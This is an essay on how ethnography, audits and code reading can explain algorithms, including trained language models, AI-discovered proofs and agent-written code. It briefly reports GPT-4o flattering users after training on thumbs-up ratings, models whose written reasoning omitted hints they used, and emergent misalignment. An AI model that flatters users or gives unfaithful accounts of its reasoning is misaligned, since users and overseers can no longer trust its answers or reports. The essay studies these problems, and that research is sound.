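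The evidence that a tool's effects depend on the organisation is mixed. The newsrooms are good evidence for it, because they reacted differently to similar software. Staff in the police department and the court resisted in much the same way even though their tools differed, which suggests that professionals who fear losing their independence may behave alike whatever the software does. Both results suggest that a tool's effects can't be predicted from its design alone. A better study would follow one product into ten or twenty workplaces, preferably ones that had adopted it at different times, and record the same things in each.

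Some details have dated. Software can now trace the outline of a face in a moment, so nobody would need to spend a week on it, and programs trained on millions of pictures are much less likely to misclassify a wall as a suitcase. But faster tools would not have given CarCorp the dealers' records or settled whether a famous basketball player should count as salient.

All three of the detailed studies of people building a system are about projects that ran into trouble. CarCorp's project stopped, the conference rejected the saliency paper, and the airport system flagged the walls. Trouble helps an observer because it makes people explain themselves, and it also makes a better story. Passi and Barocas say they chose CarCorp from several projects because the work of defining the problem was especially easy to see there. In a smoother project at the same company, the staff might have kept their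 first definition to the end.

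## Does the method still work when the system is trained, or built by other AI?

Brad could change a weight and hear how the radio station changed. The people who train a language model control its behaviour much less directly, and AI agents now write much of their code. In 2018, Seaver answered the objection about training by arguing that if you press on any algorithmic decision "you will find many human ones", such as accepting an error rate or preferring one data source to another. If you can't see a human in the loop, he added, you need to look for "a bigger loop".

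That advice can't fail, because there is always somebody who paid for the computers. A bolder claim is that the human decisions explain what the system did, and one can test that. For a trained model, a fieldworker could watch at least four kinds of decision:

| Decision | What she could watch | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Staff choosing what to collect, buy or filter out | ImageNet's team borrowed its categories from WordNet |
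| Rewards | Staff deciding which answers training should favour | OpenAI rewarded GPT-4o for users' thumbs-up ratings |
| Evaluation | Staff choosing tests and deciding whose doubts count | Some expert testers felt that the new GPT-4o was slightly off |
| Release | Managers launching a model or withdrawing it | OpenAI launched that version and withdrew it within days |

An observer at OpenAI that spring could have learned a lot about why GPT-4o began to flatter people, but not why it praised one user's bad business plan and criticised another's. That depended on a calculation with a vast set of numbers that nobody in the office had chosen or could follow. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow makes a similar point in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025). He writes that people knew how most well-designed programs worked, or at least how they were supposed to work, but with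 neural networks they can mostly only look at the inputs and outputs. This is a little too pessimistic, since Wang and colleagues found a feature inside a model that controlled its malicious answers. But they found it by measuring the model, and spending time with its makers would not have revealed it.

Seaver's claim therefore works well for a general tendency that somebody encouraged or tolerated. It works less well for behaviour nobody intended, such as emergent misalignment, and hardly at all for a single answer.

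He also wrote that algorithms work "at the pleasure of people" who can change them or turn them off. Companies can still withdraw a model, as OpenAI did, but it is harder to change one of its behaviors without affecting the rest. Brad could lower the weight of popularity and know exactly what he had changed, but the new reward OpenAI added for GPT-4o also weakened the other rewards.

### Fieldwork among the makers

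Ahmed and colleagues' *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) is an early study of the people around these models. It examines a community that grew up around how to do the most good, protect the long-term future, and prevent human extinction. Ahmed and colleagues argue that its members now form a single "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four places where this happens: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

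The study begins with an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads the book *Superintelligence*, and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the community's forums. The study is good evidence of how such a person might come to hold her views, but it can't show how those views affect her work. Suppose one evaluation team worries most about bioweapons and another about users who write in dialect. They would choose different tests, and their companies would correct different faults. To trace a model's behaviour back to the community, a researcher would have to be there when a team chose its tests.

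Ahmed and colleagues noted that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their study and warns that this reliance could lead everybody to think alike. It proposes that safety researchers document and publish their work so that outsiders can challenge it.

More recent researchers have observed the daily work more closely. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), one researcher spent 12 weeks on a team developing a language-model system with teaching experts. The study examines how the developers and the teaching experts defined "good" performance, how they justified their evaluations, and which tasks they left to the model. CarCorp's staff had a similar problem defining the "quality" of a lead, but they changed their definition to fit the data they had. People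 working with a language model also revise their criteria as they go, because they can't predict what the model will do.

*Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026) is broader and shallower. It reports interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with 36 practitioners in Europe, Canada and the United States about how they decide what an AI agent should do. More than half worked for consultancies or other companies with outside clients. Such people probably use the underlying model as supplied. They can explain what they wanted an agent to do, but not why the model inside it behaves as it does.

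None of these researchers sat with a team training one of the leading models. Company secrecy is an obvious reason, but researchers' habits may matter too. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which draws on experts' views of research on people in AI safety and AI ethics, points to incompatible ideas about evidence and low familiarity with the methods.

Seaver's bigger loop also includes people far from any laboratory, such as the poorly paid workers who label images and remove obscene posts. *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025) reports on eight months of fieldwork among people who do platform work for AI in Bangladesh. The researchers observed classes at training centres in Dhaka and Jashore, interviewed trainers and workers, and wrote biographies of some of them. Fieldwork like this can reveal judgments that a company's own staff never see. If a tired worker in Jashore marks a joke as an insult,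 for example, a model may learn to do the same. But a fieldworker would struggle to trace a single label from the worker to the model, because the worker may never find out which model used her label, and the engineers who see the result don't know that she exists.

### Doing fieldwork on the model

Some anthropologists have tried to bring the model itself into the fieldwork. *The Thick Machine* (Munk, Olesen and Jacomy, 2022) starts from a problem in anthropology. Clifford Geertz, borrowing an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, pointed out that a twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid. A thin description records the movement, while a thick one explains what it meant to the people present, which might be flirtation, a shared secret, or mockery of someone else's wink.

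Munk and colleagues treated emoji reactions on Facebook as winks, since a "haha" can express amusement, contempt or despair. They collected comments from public Danish pages and picked out cases where the same person had commented on a post and reacted to it with an emoji. They assembled 175,000 of these pairs, 35,000 for each of five reactions, and trained a small neural network on 80% of them to predict the emoji from the words of the comment.

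The network was right on 51% of the remaining comments, while guessing would have scored 20%. To compare it with people, the team built an arcade game with big emoji buttons and left it on their laboratory's conference table for five days. Their colleagues, all trained ethnographers, made 188 predictions and got 52% right. With so few predictions, the players' true figure could be between 45% and 59%, but they were clearly not much better than the machine. They correctly identified 82% of the "love" comments but only 25% of the "wow" comments.

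The team then made use of the network's failures. When it predicted a reaction correctly, the comment's meaning was usually obvious, as when somebody reacted angrily to a charity appeal and asked how much of the money went on managers' salaries. The comments it got wrong often left something to interpret. One person wrote that running through a pile of autumn leaves makes the most fabulous sound, and the network predicted "love", but he had chosen "haha", perhaps because he was embarrassed to sound childish. Munk and colleagues suggest that an ethnographer with millions of comments could start with the ones the network gets wrong.

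Using the network's mistakes to find material for ethnographers is clever, but the mistakes have different causes. The network was wrong on about half the comments, which is far too many to read, and it ignored word order, so some of its mistakes must come from crude software. Munk and colleagues accept that a different method might have caught some of the sarcasm. This is a problem for their proposal, because a better program would shorten the list of puzzling comments without making the comments themselves any clearer. One could test the idea by asking ethnographers to rate how ambiguous each comment is without telling them which ones the network got wrong.

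Munk and colleagues also argue that being unable to explain the network doesn't matter here, since the ethnographer does the interpreting. They are right, because they wanted to learn about Danish Facebook users rather than the network. An explanation would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to know why a similar network had deleted her comment.

In *Synthetic ethnography*, De Seta, Pohjonen and Knuutila (2025) focus more on the models. They argue that ethnographers can use a generative model to study the model itself, and they describe three of their own projects. The first studied deepfakes, partly by making synthetic media. The second explored how the training data of image generators represents ethnic groups, starting from the researcher's own experience. The third built an interactive tool for walking through a model's latent space.

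A latent space is a kind of map inside the model. The model represents each picture as a list of numbers, and similar pictures usually have similar numbers. A researcher could take the numbers for a Finnish wedding and an Indian one, move from the first to the second in ten equal steps, and look at the picture the model produces at each step. If every guest in the middle pictures wears a white dress or a dark suit, she has learned something about what the model treats as an ordinary wedding. The aim of Pohjonen, de Seta and Knuutila's *Latent space ethnography*, an earlier version of the proposal, was to understand how data sets, algorithms and culture are entangled in such spaces.

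An audit would instead fix the question in advance and count the dresses in a thousand pictures. A walk is better for noticing things that nobody thought to count, but another researcher might choose two other weddings and form a different impression. It makes sense to walk first and count afterwards. Either method can show that a model produces a narrow range of weddings, but to find out why, somebody would still have to ask its makers where they got their photographs.

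### Can a model be an informant?

An article in Anthropology News calls deep neural networks "as unexplainable as any human informant". Ethnographers are used to interviewing people who can't say how they do things, so perhaps they could interview a model the same way.

Whether the method works depends on what researchers want to ask about. In *Synthetic Interlocutors* (2024), researchers connected a language model to material from three ethnographic projects, so that it answered questions using relevant passages retrieved from that material. They found the conversations uneasy but useful for revisiting old fieldwork. A researcher who does this has to check every interesting answer against her notes, because the model can generate a remark that sounds just like an informant but that nobody made.

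A model is harder to use as an informant about itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the units and carrying the one, which is how people explain addition in the texts it learned from but not what the network did.

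A model's written reasoning can also leave out things that affected its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a model had used the hint. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. A researcher who relied on the written reasoning would therefore have missed the hint's influence in most cases.

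Self-reports can still be useful, though. Betley's team kept testing their malicious model partly because it had given its own alignment a low score. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also from 2025, Jack Lindsey added the internal pattern for a particular concept to a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, which is unreliable but far better than chance. All these models are at least a year old, so results for newer ones may differ.

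Human informants are unreliable too, as Jerry Solinas was about his elliptic curves, but a researcher can check a model's account more thoroughly than a person's. She can repeat a question a thousand times, change one word of it, or measure the model's internal activity while it answers.

However, some of the usual interview tactics don't work on a model. Some of Seaver's interviewees opened up over repeat interviews, but a company trains its model to describe itself in a certain way, and rapport with the researcher won't make it more candid. A model also can't leave the company and then speak freely, as a former employee might. Its account of itself is best treated as a lead to check, like a rumour heard at a conference.

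### An algorithm whose main ideas came from AI

In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), which solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects everything in a network. Suppose that four towns need cables, and that the possible links have these prices in thousands of euros:

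| Link | A–B | B–C | A–C | C–D | B–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The cheapest solution is A–B, B–C and C–D, for a total of 7. A–C costs less than C–D, but adding it would waste money because A and C are already connected through B.

Since 1995, computer scientists had had a method that takes linear time, meaning the work grows only in proportion to the number of links, but it relied on random choices. Without randomness, the best known guarantee, from 2000, was a running time longer than linear by a factor that stays below 5 for any network anybody could build. So hardly anyone needed the new algorithm for laying cables, but people wanted to know whether linear time was possible without random choices.

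According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Khanna and his colleagues wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

We know the purpose of this algorithm because people had set the goal long before the model existed. The paper's proof shows what each step contributes to the result, which is one kind of reason for the step. Kroll's question about alternatives is harder to answer. We would need to know whether the model first tried an obvious approach that failed, and whether it adapted an old idea, and if so, whose. The answers may be in the prompts, the model's written reasoning and its first drafts, if anybody kept them. The published version can't be a full record, because the authors simplified it.

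This gap is not entirely new, because mathematicians have always left out their failed attempts. But a colleague could ask a human author about them, whereas a model does not normally remember a past conversation unless somebody gives it the record. A researcher could, however, give the same version of the model the same problem a hundred times and see which ideas keep coming up, which nobody can do with a person. This would show how the model tends to approach the problem, though not how it reached the original solution.

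Even full access to the designers sometimes leaves an important fact unknown. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm for the same problem and proved that no method without randomness could be faster by more than a constant factor, but they couldn't determine how fast it was. The new result implies that their algorithm runs in linear time.

Other papers from the same month describe the division of labour differently. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), about choosing a spanning tree that doesn't overload any link, credits Claude Opus 5.5 with discovering a first, more complicated algorithm, which the authors then simplified, replacing one of its subroutines. This tells a reader which part to ask the authors about. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) says only that its authors developed the main ideas "through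 discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra", which leaves open who suggested what. *On the Communication Complexity of Shortcut Set Computation* (2026) says its authors used ChatGPT to review arguments and correct some details of the proofs, but not to develop the main ideas.

These statements are testimony, like Solinas's email. Saved conversations would be better evidence, and they would also help because such work is becoming common. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls that in 2022 he dreamed of an AI that could fill in the details of his proofs. He had not imagined that within five years AI would find the proofs themselves.

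An ethnographer would still have plenty to observe. The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) reports that many proofs made with AI are too big for people to digest. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but somebody has to decide whether anyone understands it and which parts need simplifying. When authors argue over whether a step is clear enough to publish, they use the kind of unwritten judgment that fieldworkers are good at noticing.

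### When an agent writes the code

Google's chief executive said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. Two years later AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. These figures measure how much of the code AI wrote, which can differ from how many of the decisions it made. If an engineer writes 20 lines of instructions and an agent turns them into 1,980 lines of code, AI has written 99% of the text, whether the engineer's 20 lines contain every important choice or almost none.

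If the Maynooth team had asked an agent to "count the ghost estates in this database" without defining a ghost estate, the agent would have had to pick a threshold. It might have picked 50%, and a busy researcher might have looked at the map, thought it reasonable and published it. An ethnographer in the office would have seen somebody type a sentence and accept the result, with no discussion of 25% or 30% to overhear.

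She might find the discussion in the agent's transcript, which lists the instructions it received, the files it opened, the commands it ran and the results. Stuart Geiger and David Ribes showed with Wikipedia that a researcher can reconstruct how people work together from the logs they leave, a method they called trace ethnography. The transcript would normally include any thresholds the agent tried and rejected, whereas Brad may have left no record of the settings he dropped.

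A transcript contains two kinds of evidence. The commands and their results show what the agent did, and a researcher can often run them again. The agent's written reasons are closer to testimony, and training can make them misleading, as Google's accident with the penalty for shortcuts showed. Some companies also show users only a summary of a model's reasoning. A team with dozens of agents can produce far more text in a day than anybody can read in a week. The researcher may therefore need another AI to search it, and will then have to check that AI too.

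Researchers have begun to work with such material. *The interpreter as developer* (2026) studies the conversations in which its author, a professional interpreter, directed an AI agent to build a tool for interpreters. This solves the problem of access, since the author was there for every decision. But the same person gave the instructions, used the tool and analysed the results, and would find it hard to notice a choice the agent had made that they had never thought about.

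*Configuration Work* (2025) gives three reasons why it is hard to watch other people use AI: models give each user different answers, companies keep them closed, and employees often start using them on their own initiative, sometimes where others disapprove. Its researchers therefore invited people to a studio and made their usual tasks awkward, so that AI's role was easier to see. For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), researchers watched 14 programmers over Zoom for an hour each as they worked on their own projects. That is closer to ordinary work, but an hour is too short to see whether anyone later regrets accepting a piece of code.

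Part of the design context in this case is no longer human, because the agent chose the 50% figure. The researcher accepted it without considering another, and probably nobody at the company that trained the agent had ever thought about ghost estates. Seaver could say that the figure still leads back to people, since the researcher accepted it, the company trained the agent, and workers rated its earlier answers. It may even come from Kitchin's own articles, if they were in the training data. Seaver would be right, and this is a good reason to study more than one office, but these people made the agent's choice possible without making it themselves.

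A researcher can find out how large that part is. Suppose ten members of the team each ask the same agent, in their own words, to count the ghost estates, and all ten get a threshold of 50%. One of them then tries two other agents and gets 30% and 10%. The threshold here depends on the agent rather than on who asks, so the researcher should study the agents and how their developers trained them. If instead the ten thresholds differ because each person described the problem differently, she should stay in the office and find out what they think a ghost estate is.

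## What can ethnography not show about an algorithm?

A researcher can spend a year in an office and learn exactly what her colleagues mean by a ghost estate without ever looking at the program that counts them. Kitchin makes this criticism of Rosenberg's study of a software company and Takhteyev's study of an open-source team. He thinks both reveal a great deal about how people produce software, but neither takes the algorithms apart or explains in detail what they do.

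Christin notes that most ethnographers of technology don't focus on algorithms themselves, because they can study only the places and practices they have access to. Schinkel writes that anthropologists who look for algorithms often "return empty-handed".

### Studying the technique directly

Even with better access, an ethnographer might not learn how an algorithm's methods developed. In *Engines of Order*, Rieder (2020) gives the example of the Google search team that Amit Singhal used to run. He expects that a workplace study of the team would be very interesting but would hardly explain how its methods grew out of earlier ones. Singhal had been one of the last doctoral students of Gerard Salton, a pioneer of computer text search, and Rieder traces the field's foundations to the 1960s and 1970s, decades before an ethnographer could have observed Singhal's team.

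Rieder therefore studies what he calls algorithmic techniques, the general methods that programmers learn and then adapt to each task. One technique for sorting a list is to take the items one at a time and insert each in its proper place, as many bridge players do with their cards. Companies keep their finished systems secret, but most techniques are public. For example, anyone can study PageRank, even though nobody outside Google knows exactly how it ranks pages today.

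Another of Rieder's cases is the Bayes classifier, a method from the early 1960s that can sort messages into spam and ordinary mail. In its simplest form, it treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose that half of all messages are spam, and that "cheap" and "pills" are each ten times as common in spam as in other mail. The classifier would give a message with both words odds of 10 × 10, or 100 to 1, a 99% chance of being spam. But if the two words always appear together, the second adds no information, and the true odds are 10 to 1, or 91%. A filter that deletes everything above 95% would delete this message because it counted the same evidence twice.

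An ethnographer could sit with the filter's developers for months without hearing about the double counting, because the developers may not know about it themselves. Rieder points out that installing a free machine-learning library and training a first classifier takes hardly more than an hour, and that developers often use such packages with only a broad idea of how they work.

Seaver answers the complaint that the algorithm disappears by arguing that it should. He adapts a remark about art by the anthropologist Alfred Gell, writing that the ultimate aim of an anthropology of algorithms must be to dissolve them. This aim is reasonable for someone who wants to understand a music company, but it doesn't help a person whose messages the filter keeps deleting.

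A more modest reply is that ethnographers can explain the algorithm if they choose to. Passi and Barocas followed CarCorp's model down to the credit range that Alex couldn't split, and Jaton explained how his researchers built and tested their saliency program. So Kitchin's complaint applies to how some people have used the method, not to a limit of the method. But to explain an algorithm, the fieldworker needs technical training or a colleague who has it. Rieder had been developing software for about 20 years when he wrote his book, and he doubts that most humanities scholars could learn to meaningfully read any but the most trivial code.

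Studying techniques also leaves things out because, as Rieder accepts, every actual program results from applying a technique in local circumstances. A reader can learn from a textbook that the filter counts some clues twice, but not whose mail the company trained it on or why somebody chose 95%.

### Who lets a researcher in

Ethnographers can rarely choose their sites freely. Kitchin notes that open-source teams are somewhat easier to enter than companies, but the proprietary algorithms that may interest researchers more are not in open-source code. In the three detailed field studies of people building systems, each researcher was already on the staff or had the support of somebody in charge, and none of them watched the people who decide what Google or Facebook shows first.

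It is hard to guess which way the picture is distorted by studying only organisations that admit researchers. The projects in all three studies ran into trouble, so these organisations may not be unusually proud of their work. Once a researcher is inside, a veto over publication or a non-disclosure agreement can stop her from publishing some of what she finds. Her findings also depend on which staff like to talk. She may hear a great deal from an enthusiastic product manager and almost nothing from the programmer who wrote most of the code.

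These problems affect some conclusions much more than others. Even if CarCorp is unusual, its case is enough to refute the claim that companies always settle their goals before they look at their data. But the case can't show how common CarCorp's approach is.

Selection affects other methods too. X published its code but replaced the weights with zeros. Kitchin reports that companies try to detect and block the automated accounts that outsiders use to test their systems, and an auditor who can test only the sites that fail to block her has an unrepresentative sample.

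People don't always do what they say they do, and even long observation may not reveal the difference, because much of programming happens silently on a screen. An observer may watch someone type for forty minutes and then have to ask what he was doing. She also depends on other people for everything that happened before she arrived. Their answers can be sincere but wrong, as Jerry Solinas's memory of the curve seeds was.

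The best check on what programmers tell an ethnographer is usually a record the team made for its own use. Suppose a programmer tells her that the team always tests a new model on older customers before releasing it, but the version history contains such a test for only 3 of the last 20 releases. He may have been describing a rule that the team neglects, or the three releases he worked on himself. She can ask him which he meant, but someone with only the version history could not.

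### Thirty meetings without a mention

A fieldworker who attends 30 meetings and never hears anyone mention race may want to write that the team hardly ever discusses it. Some arithmetic shows how much she can claim. If the topic comes up in a share *p* of all meetings, and the meetings are independent of one another, the chance of hearing nothing in 30 of them is (1 − *p*)³⁰. To find the highest share that is still reasonably compatible with silence, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

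(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05

The answer is *p* = 0.095, so the team might still discuss race in almost one meeting out of ten, or about five times a year if it meets weekly. Dividing 3 by the number of meetings gives nearly the same figure. She would have to sit through 300 meetings without hearing race discussed to bring the limit down to 1%.

Even the 10% holds only if she picked her 30 meetings at random, and fieldworkers seldom do. They usually stay for one continuous period. Suppose a team holds 50 weekly meetings a year and discusses race in only four consecutive ones, after an annual legal review. If she attended 30 meetings chosen at random, she would have a 2% chance of missing all four. If she arrived in a random week and attended 30 in a row, the chance would be 34%.

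The calculation also covers only that team's meetings. People may settle the matter in private messages or leave it to another department. Kitchin warns that researchers can't extrapolate from one or a few encounters with an algorithm to all cases. He recommends comparing several cases or running a series of experiments on one algorithm under different conditions.

Ethnographers can answer that they don't do fieldwork to estimate rates. An ethnographer who notices that nobody raised a subject in 30 meetings can ask why, and the reply may matter more than how often the subject comes up. "Legal handles that" and "it has never come up" would both explain the silence, but they describe very different companies. This is a good answer if the ethnographer also avoids words like "rarely" and "typically", which are claims about rates.

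### Errors that nobody in the office can see

The council's fraud software shows why fieldwork is a poor way to detect unequal treatment. The investigators open only cases that score 70 or more, so an observer beside them never sees the honest claimants the software left alone or the dishonest ones it missed. Without those cases, she can't calculate an error rate for any group.

She would have trouble even if she could follow everyone. Suppose the software wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants born in the country and 4% of those born abroad. Among 50 honest people from each group, she should expect one false alarm in the first group and two in the second. With numbers this small, chance would hide or reverse the difference about four times in ten. By the usual statistical standards, an auditor would need roughly 1,140 honest claimants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the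 gap. The auditor would also need a reliable way to tell who was honest, which can be the hardest part.

Auditors have found many differences in how algorithms treat people that nobody would have noticed one case at a time. Christin cites studies that found racial discrimination in the delivery of online advertisements and price discrimination on shopping sites. A shopper who sees a price can't tell what the site is showing other people. *Auditing Algorithms: Understanding Algorithmic Systems from the Outside In* summarises the main audits of two decades, in areas including health and politics, and uses search engines to illustrate good practice. One common design is the sock puppet audit, in which a program poses as many different users and records what each one gets.

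Seaver countered in 2017, in a passage Christin quotes, that auditors take part in "enacting" an algorithm as a black box when they treat its inside "as unknowable". They set out to overcome the company's secrecy, but they work within it by studying only the system's inputs and outputs.

The criticism has some merit. Suppose auditors find that a site shows advertisements for well-paid jobs to more men than women. The advertisers may have asked for men, women may be more expensive to reach because other advertisers are bidding for them, or the system may have learned from who clicked in the past. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the auditors may not be able to tell them apart. Kitchin agrees that reverse engineering usually gives only "fuzzy glimpses" of how a system works, and says that outsiders can do little more than guess what its designers intended.

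But an auditor can test a system from outside without believing that its inside is unknowable. Obermeyer's team first tested the hospital tool's scores and then traced the result to what the tool predicted. Seaver's criticism applies only to researchers who stop after the first step. Auditors could also make the same criticism of an ethnographer who describes an office for 300 pages but never explains the program, since the program is still a black box to the reader.

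### Old news and private notes

Jaton left his laboratory in December 2015 and published his article in 2017, which is quick for fieldwork, but software can change a lot in that time. According to the blogger glinden (2023), internet companies run tens of thousands of A/B tests every year. If a company ran 10,000 tests a year and adopted one new version in ten, it would change its product 2,000 times in the two years it might take an ethnographer to publish. Her description of the ranking formula would be out of date by then.

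The measure a company uses to judge an algorithm can change more slowly than the algorithm itself. According to the same blog post, the company has to choose this measure to decide whether one version is better than another, and all the testing then pushes the product toward it, even if it is the wrong measure. A fieldworker who found out why Facebook's managers chose clicks, likes and reshares would have learned something that could stay relevant through thousands of versions of the feed. Kitchin's warning that one version of an algorithm is only a snapshot applies at least as much to people who read code as to ethnographers.

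The criticism that nobody can check an ethnographer's notes is harder to answer. Anyone can run Valsorda's program and get the same curve seeds, but readers can't question Brad at Whisper, because both names are pseudonyms. They also have to trust that Passi and Barocas chose fairly from their notes. Most ethnographers are surely honest, but even an honest observer can mishear a remark or remember best what suits her argument, and she has promised to hide the names of the people who could correct her.

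One remedy is for researchers to share their field notes. Publishing them in full would often break a promise of confidentiality, and removing everything that could identify a member of a six-person team might leave little to read. It would be better for an archive to hold the notes under strict conditions and let a second researcher, bound by the same promises, check a sample of the published claims against them. Informants would have to agree to this at the start, and some would talk less freely as a result, particularly if they feared that a court could order the archive to release the notes.

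Another remedy is for a second researcher to revisit the site, but a second visit can be hard to interpret, as anthropologists learned from the Mexican village of Tepoztlán. Robert Redfield described the village in 1930 as largely harmonious. Oscar Lewis began work there in 1943 and found poverty, suspicion and violence. The village had changed in the meantime, but the two men had also looked for different things. Redfield later wrote that he had implicitly been asking what the villagers enjoyed, while Lewis had been asking what they suffered from.

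A repeat study of a software company would be easier to interpret if the company had kept old versions of its software and its meeting records. A second researcher who found the radio team relying on statistics could use them to check whether Brad's successors had stopped tuning the stations by ear or whether the first researcher had exaggerated how much Brad's team did this. But the first researcher would need to tell her, in confidence, which company to visit.

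Researchers can also work in teams. Kitchin thinks that studying everything around an algorithm, from its finance to its legal setting, is manageable as a large case study, especially for a team. A programmer can study the code while a sociologist observes the meetings, or one researcher can follow the supplier while another follows the customer. Two observers in the same meeting can write separate notes and compare them afterwards. If both recorded that the manager ignored an objection, and they hadn't discussed it before writing their notes, that is better evidence than one person's impression. However, a company that is reluctant to admit one researcher will be even more reluctant to admit a team.

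### Which method for which question?

Kitchin recommends combining two or more methods, since each covers some of what the others miss. The choice of methods depends on the research question.

| Question | Code reading | Audit | Design documents | Ethnography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What rule does the system apply? | Yes, for written rules in code that the company really runs; seldom for a trained model | Roughly | The rule its makers intended | Only if somebody shows it to the researcher |
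| Does it make more mistakes about one group? | Seldom | Yes, with enough cases and known right answers | If the makers tested for this and reported it | No |
| Why did the makers choose this design? | Sometimes, from comments | No | The reasons they wrote down | Often, including reasons nobody wrote down |
| How do people use the results? | No | Only indirectly | How the makers expected people to use them | Yes, in the places observed |
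| How common is a problem across organisations? | Only if many publish their code | Yes, if outsiders can test many systems | Yes, if many files are open and comparable | No |
| Can a stranger check the findings? | Yes, if the code is public | Usually, until the system changes | Partly | With difficulty |

Design documents look good in this table on the assumption that they exist, are honest and are available to the reader. For most systems, at least one of these is untrue.

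A dispute about Wikipedia's bots shows what researchers can gain by combining methods. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Milena Tsvetkova and three colleagues counted how often bots undid one another's edits over ten years. On the English Wikipedia, each bot undid other bots' edits 105 times on average, while the figure for human editors was about 3. The researchers interpreted many of these cases as conflicts, some lasting years, and newspapers reported that the bots were at war.

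Geiger and Halfaker repeated the analysis later that year. They began with the same kind of public data, but they also read individual cases closely, using the notes attached to each edit and what they knew about how Wikipedians run their bots. Many of the apparent fights had an innocent explanation. For example, a Wikipedia page called A might automatically send readers to an article called B. If an editor changes the article's name from B to C, a bot points page A to C. If another editor later restores the name B, a second bot points page A back to B. In the log, the second bot has undone the first bot's edit, although both were doing the same job correctly.

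A few examples like this would not have settled the matter, because the other cases might still have been real fights. So Geiger and Halfaker wrote a program to sort the cases into types using the notes on the edits, and found that the overwhelming majority were routine or even cooperative work. They also published their data and code, so readers who suspect that they undercounted the fights can change the categories and count again.
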